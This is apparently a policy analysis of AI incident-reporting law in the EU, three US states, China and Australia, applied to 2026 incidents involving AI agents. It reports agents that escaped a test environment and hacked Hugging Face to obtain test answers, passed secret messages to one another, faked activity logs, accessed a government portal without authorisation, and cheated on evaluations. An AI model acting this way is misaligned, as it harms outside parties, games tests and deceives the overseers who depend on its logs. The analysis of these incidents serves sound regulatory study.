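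The patterns may include data on near misses, which the code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. The code requires companies to report near misses to the AI Office only in connection with an incident that did happen. It also asks companies to look for incidents in press and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. An entry in AIM or the AI Incident Database could alert a company to an incident that it then has to report.

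The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its fields follow Commitment 9. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm group act legal, points out that a template for reports in several stages ought to have a clear field for the stage. It also questions whether the Commission's assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing will hold in practice. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the code leaves open.

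The AI Office could not enforce these duties during their first year. Its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 73 also formally applies from 2 August 2026, as planned. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force and amended Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties of deployers. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it has almost nothing to apply to until those sections take effect. That happens on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such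 as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for the duty to report.

In the preamble, the European Union says that compliance has been more burdensome than expected because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The delay in setting up authorities directly affects incident reporting, because a provider cannot report to an authority that does not yet exist.

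Many systems will be exempt from the duty even after those dates. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for ten years without the provider having to report an incident, as long as the design didn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

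The omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Providers of high-risk systems in either category report serious incidents to the AI Office, by the same deadlines as under Article 73. If Google sold a recruitment tool built on its own Gemini model, it would report to the AI Office, but a start-up that built the same tool on Gemini would report to a national authority. Other regulators still supervise systems built on a company's own model if the systems are used in regulated products, critical infrastructure or the courts, or if they are provided by police forces, border authorities or, in certain cases, financial institutions.

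This arrangement puts reports about the largest AI companies in one place, where staff can compare a model's failures with those of the products built on it. The AI Office can also fine these companies for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including the duty to report. It must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home country, which may not be where the harm occurred.

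As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have issued the final guidance on Article 73, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. The consultation on a draft ended in November 2025. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but Latvijas Banka still listed the text as a draft after the omnibus had passed. Some of the draft is already out of date. It tells all providers of high-risk systems to report to national authorities, and it names machinery as a product covered by Article 73. The omnibus has since moved machinery to a list of products, including cars and aircraft, that Article 73 does not cover.

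## National reporting laws and the AI agent incidents of 2026

The EU is not alone in requiring companies to report AI failures. California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and China has rules that cover AI along with other software. The three states define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI. One of four things must have happened:

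- someone gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury followed;
- a catastrophic risk came true, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage of more than $1 billion;
- the developer lost control of a model, and death or bodily injury followed;
- a model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

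| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | No; anonymised yearly report to legislators from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Not automatically |
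| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general; in 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | Not automatically |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators | Cybersecurity incident graded "relatively major" or worse | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace administration | Not automatically |

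New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Sources differ on when the duties in the Illinois law begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028, while Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an overview from the think tank CEPA, gives the beginning of 2027. The 72-hour reporting period in Illinois starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

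The reports can be very short. California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York and Illinois require the same four items. A developer can complete a report without explaining why the model failed, and in California it may add later discoveries but does not have to.

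None of these laws uses the OECD's terms "AI incident" or "AI hazard". California's definition of an AI model matches the OECD's definition of an AI system almost word for word, but the state's threshold for reporting is far higher than the OECD's threshold for a serious incident. If a patient died because a model recommended the wrong drug, the OECD would class the death as a serious AI incident. The state laws would cover it only if the developer had lost control of the model or someone had gained unauthorised access to its weights. SB 53 lets California accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule but has no such provision for foreign rules, so a company that had already reported an incident to the AI Office in Brussels would have to report it to California separately.

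China's measures, in force since November 2025, don't use OECD terms either. They require the organisation whose network suffers the incident to report it, so a Chinese hosting platform would have to report a major break-in whether a person or an AI agent carried it out. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Banned political content would trigger that duty, but a wrong drug dose would do so only if the answer also broke the law.

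### The Hugging Face breach under four sets of rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible and that at least one of the models behind them was unreleased. Nobody was hurt, and the known financial damage was limited.

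The breach was an AI incident under the OECD's definition if Hugging Face's costs count as harm to property. The definition covers harm from developing AI as well as from using it, so it applies even though the model was unreleased. Calling the breach a *serious* incident would be hard to justify. If Hugging Face had blocked the agents, the event would have been a hazard.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply. A hacking test is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the article took effect only in August.

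Article 55, which sets out the duty for general-purpose models, is much harder to apply. OpenAI notified the AI Office, according to GovAI, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta conclude that the breach arguably caused none of the serious harms that the Act lists. They add that cybersecurity breaches do count under the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI had also signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so it had a reason to report even if the Act alone did not require it.

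Only California's law was in force among the three state laws. Three of its triggers require injury, death or enormous damage, and the remaining trigger is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena found it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence became stronger in late August, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, to which OpenAI had given access, published an investigation. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

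The exception for tests probably would not have excused OpenAI from reporting, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI increase the possible consequences of agents' actions, and that this incident fell far short of mass injury.

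California officials decided that SB 53 did not cover the breach. On 10 August, about two weeks before the investigators published, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold". His office later told Mission Local that the state never intended SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That describes the law fairly, but Arnold and Llerena object that the deception trigger has the order backwards, because officials often need the details that a report should supply to judge whether a model was deceptive or dangerous.

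### Unreleased models and the research exemption

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to the news service MLex (2026), but it is unclear how that applies when a laboratory test accidentally becomes a real attack. On a literal reading, OpenAI had no obligations to the AI Office because it was testing an unreleased model. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world.

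Uuk's reading fits the exemption's apparent purpose, which is to free researchers from product rules while their experiments affect nobody else. This experiment affected another company. But ruling out the exemption would not be enough to trigger the duties in Article 55. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that those duties begin once a provider places a model on the market. OpenAI has described the model mainly responsible as an internal research model that it never released.

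The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". His objection is reasonable where a company has five days to decide whether to file a report.

### Late and missing reports

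Some agent incidents were harder to detect than the Hugging Face breach. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used roughly 18,000 posts to message one another over two months. Outside researchers found the posts. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, though its leadership had known for weeks. It later filed a report with the European Commission. The Commission would not disclose when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report "without undue delay".

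Nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy either. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, according to The Next Web, so neither the code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches nor its 15-day deadline for serious harm clearly applied. The OECD's definition of a hazard covers such a case, but Article 55 does not mention hazards.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew of another OpenAI incident, known as "RubyGems", but had received no official report on it. Outside the EU, companies were often not required to report incidents to anyone. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI says it discovered this only in August. Fischer and Presta write that it then waited a month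 before informing the government, by email to a general public inbox. They add that Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

A stricter reporting deadline would have helped in Australia once OpenAI knew of the breach, but not during the weeks before. Monitoring also failed in the German wiki case. GovAI's list of how the public learned of the recent incidents includes independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators, but no official reporting channels.

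### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI's first two recommendations would extend companies' reporting duties to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. These changes would cover both the German wiki incident and the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to decide whether a model was on the market.

Arnold and Llerena also want companies to report events before harm occurs, since the government will usually hear about mass injury or enormous damage without a reporting law. They propose that reporting should depend on how much the government or the public would learn about AI risks from an event. Reportable events would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's security. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if no harm followed. Their argument is strongest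 for short forms like California's, because a notice with four items takes a company very little effort. They would keep narrow triggers for disclosures that take substantial work.

Three more of GovAI's recommendations concern finding out what went wrong:

- independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer;
- rules on which data developers must preserve.

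*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) is a good guide to what such data should include: activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. An investigator can use these to distinguish between a fault in the model, a malicious instruction the agent picked up while working, and a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

OpenAI's choices show why GovAI wants independent investigations. The company let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. They still learned a great deal about the agents, but an investigator with legal powers could also have asked what OpenAI's managers knew in May and why testing continued.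 In 2024, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommended reporting AI incidents to an independent body and described how an investigative safety board could analyse their root causes.

GovAI's remaining two recommendations are to pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly, and to require developers to plan fixes, with follow-up checks and a way to share lessons across the industry. The EU's rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely. This may be the most serious omission, because several companies' agents broke out of tests within a few months of each other.

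OpenAI has also asked for stricter rules. In August it proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could form a "moat" protecting large developers from smaller rivals, but also that the protections might be needed. The content of the proposal matters more than OpenAI's motives, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and reporting deadlines cannot fix that. Legislators could limit the effect on competition by applying the monitoring duty only to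 the largest developers, as SB 53 already does with some of its requirements.

### The costs of reporting more

Near misses could be extremely common. METR has reported that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. If each attempt were reportable, officials would receive a great many reports and learn little from most of them. The Commission's worry about overwhelming authorities with reports therefore applies more strongly to near misses than to actual harm. Legislators would have to set a threshold, such as whether an agent left its test environment or reached a system it had no permission to use. A company can establish either without deciding whether the model was deceptive. Arnold and Llerena suggest that regulators should be able to adjust the list of reportable events, because some types of event will become familiar and no longer be worth reporting.

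They also argue that most events do not need a report within days. Engineers still containing an incident could send a brief notice first and the details later, and less urgent cases could go into periodic reports.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. A useful report may describe a weakness that attackers could exploit or a model unknown to competitors. California exempts the reports from its public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. This should make companies more candid, but it also prevents other developers from learning from the reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that information held only by a state agency with little authority is of limited use. They want states to share it with the federal government and, where it is safe, with the public. They note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act already allows the EU to exchange confidential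 information with other countries under agreements.

Reporting duties could also discourage testing. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more alarming behaviour than one that barely tests them, so it will face more paperwork and bad publicity if every finding must be reported. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reporting by skipping the assessments, and would let companies anonymise and combine some reports. Safe harbours would also help, but if they were too generous, a company could avoid the consequences of negligence by reporting it promptly.

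### What governments had done by December 2026

The United States had no federal law that clearly required companies to report such breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord committing them to controls and audits. California's definition of a critical safety incident was still narrow, but the state's attorney general had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Illinois's new law requires independent audits of frontier developers, which California and New York do not require.

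The EU's AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Its first requests to frontier developers asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission said in December that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies, though some accounts describe this as an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal proceedings could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission treats them that way, it may be able to penalise the companies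 without settling whether they had a duty to report.

Australia has gone furthest towards requiring reports about misbehaving agents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory reporting and a new AI regulator, with legislation to follow in 2027. However, Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation as saying only that the government should "consider" time-bound reporting that includes "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". This wording differs from the OECD's but could cover events that the OECD would class as hazards. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they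 currently decide for themselves whether to report them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government published the review's recommendations but kept its findings on the breach confidential.
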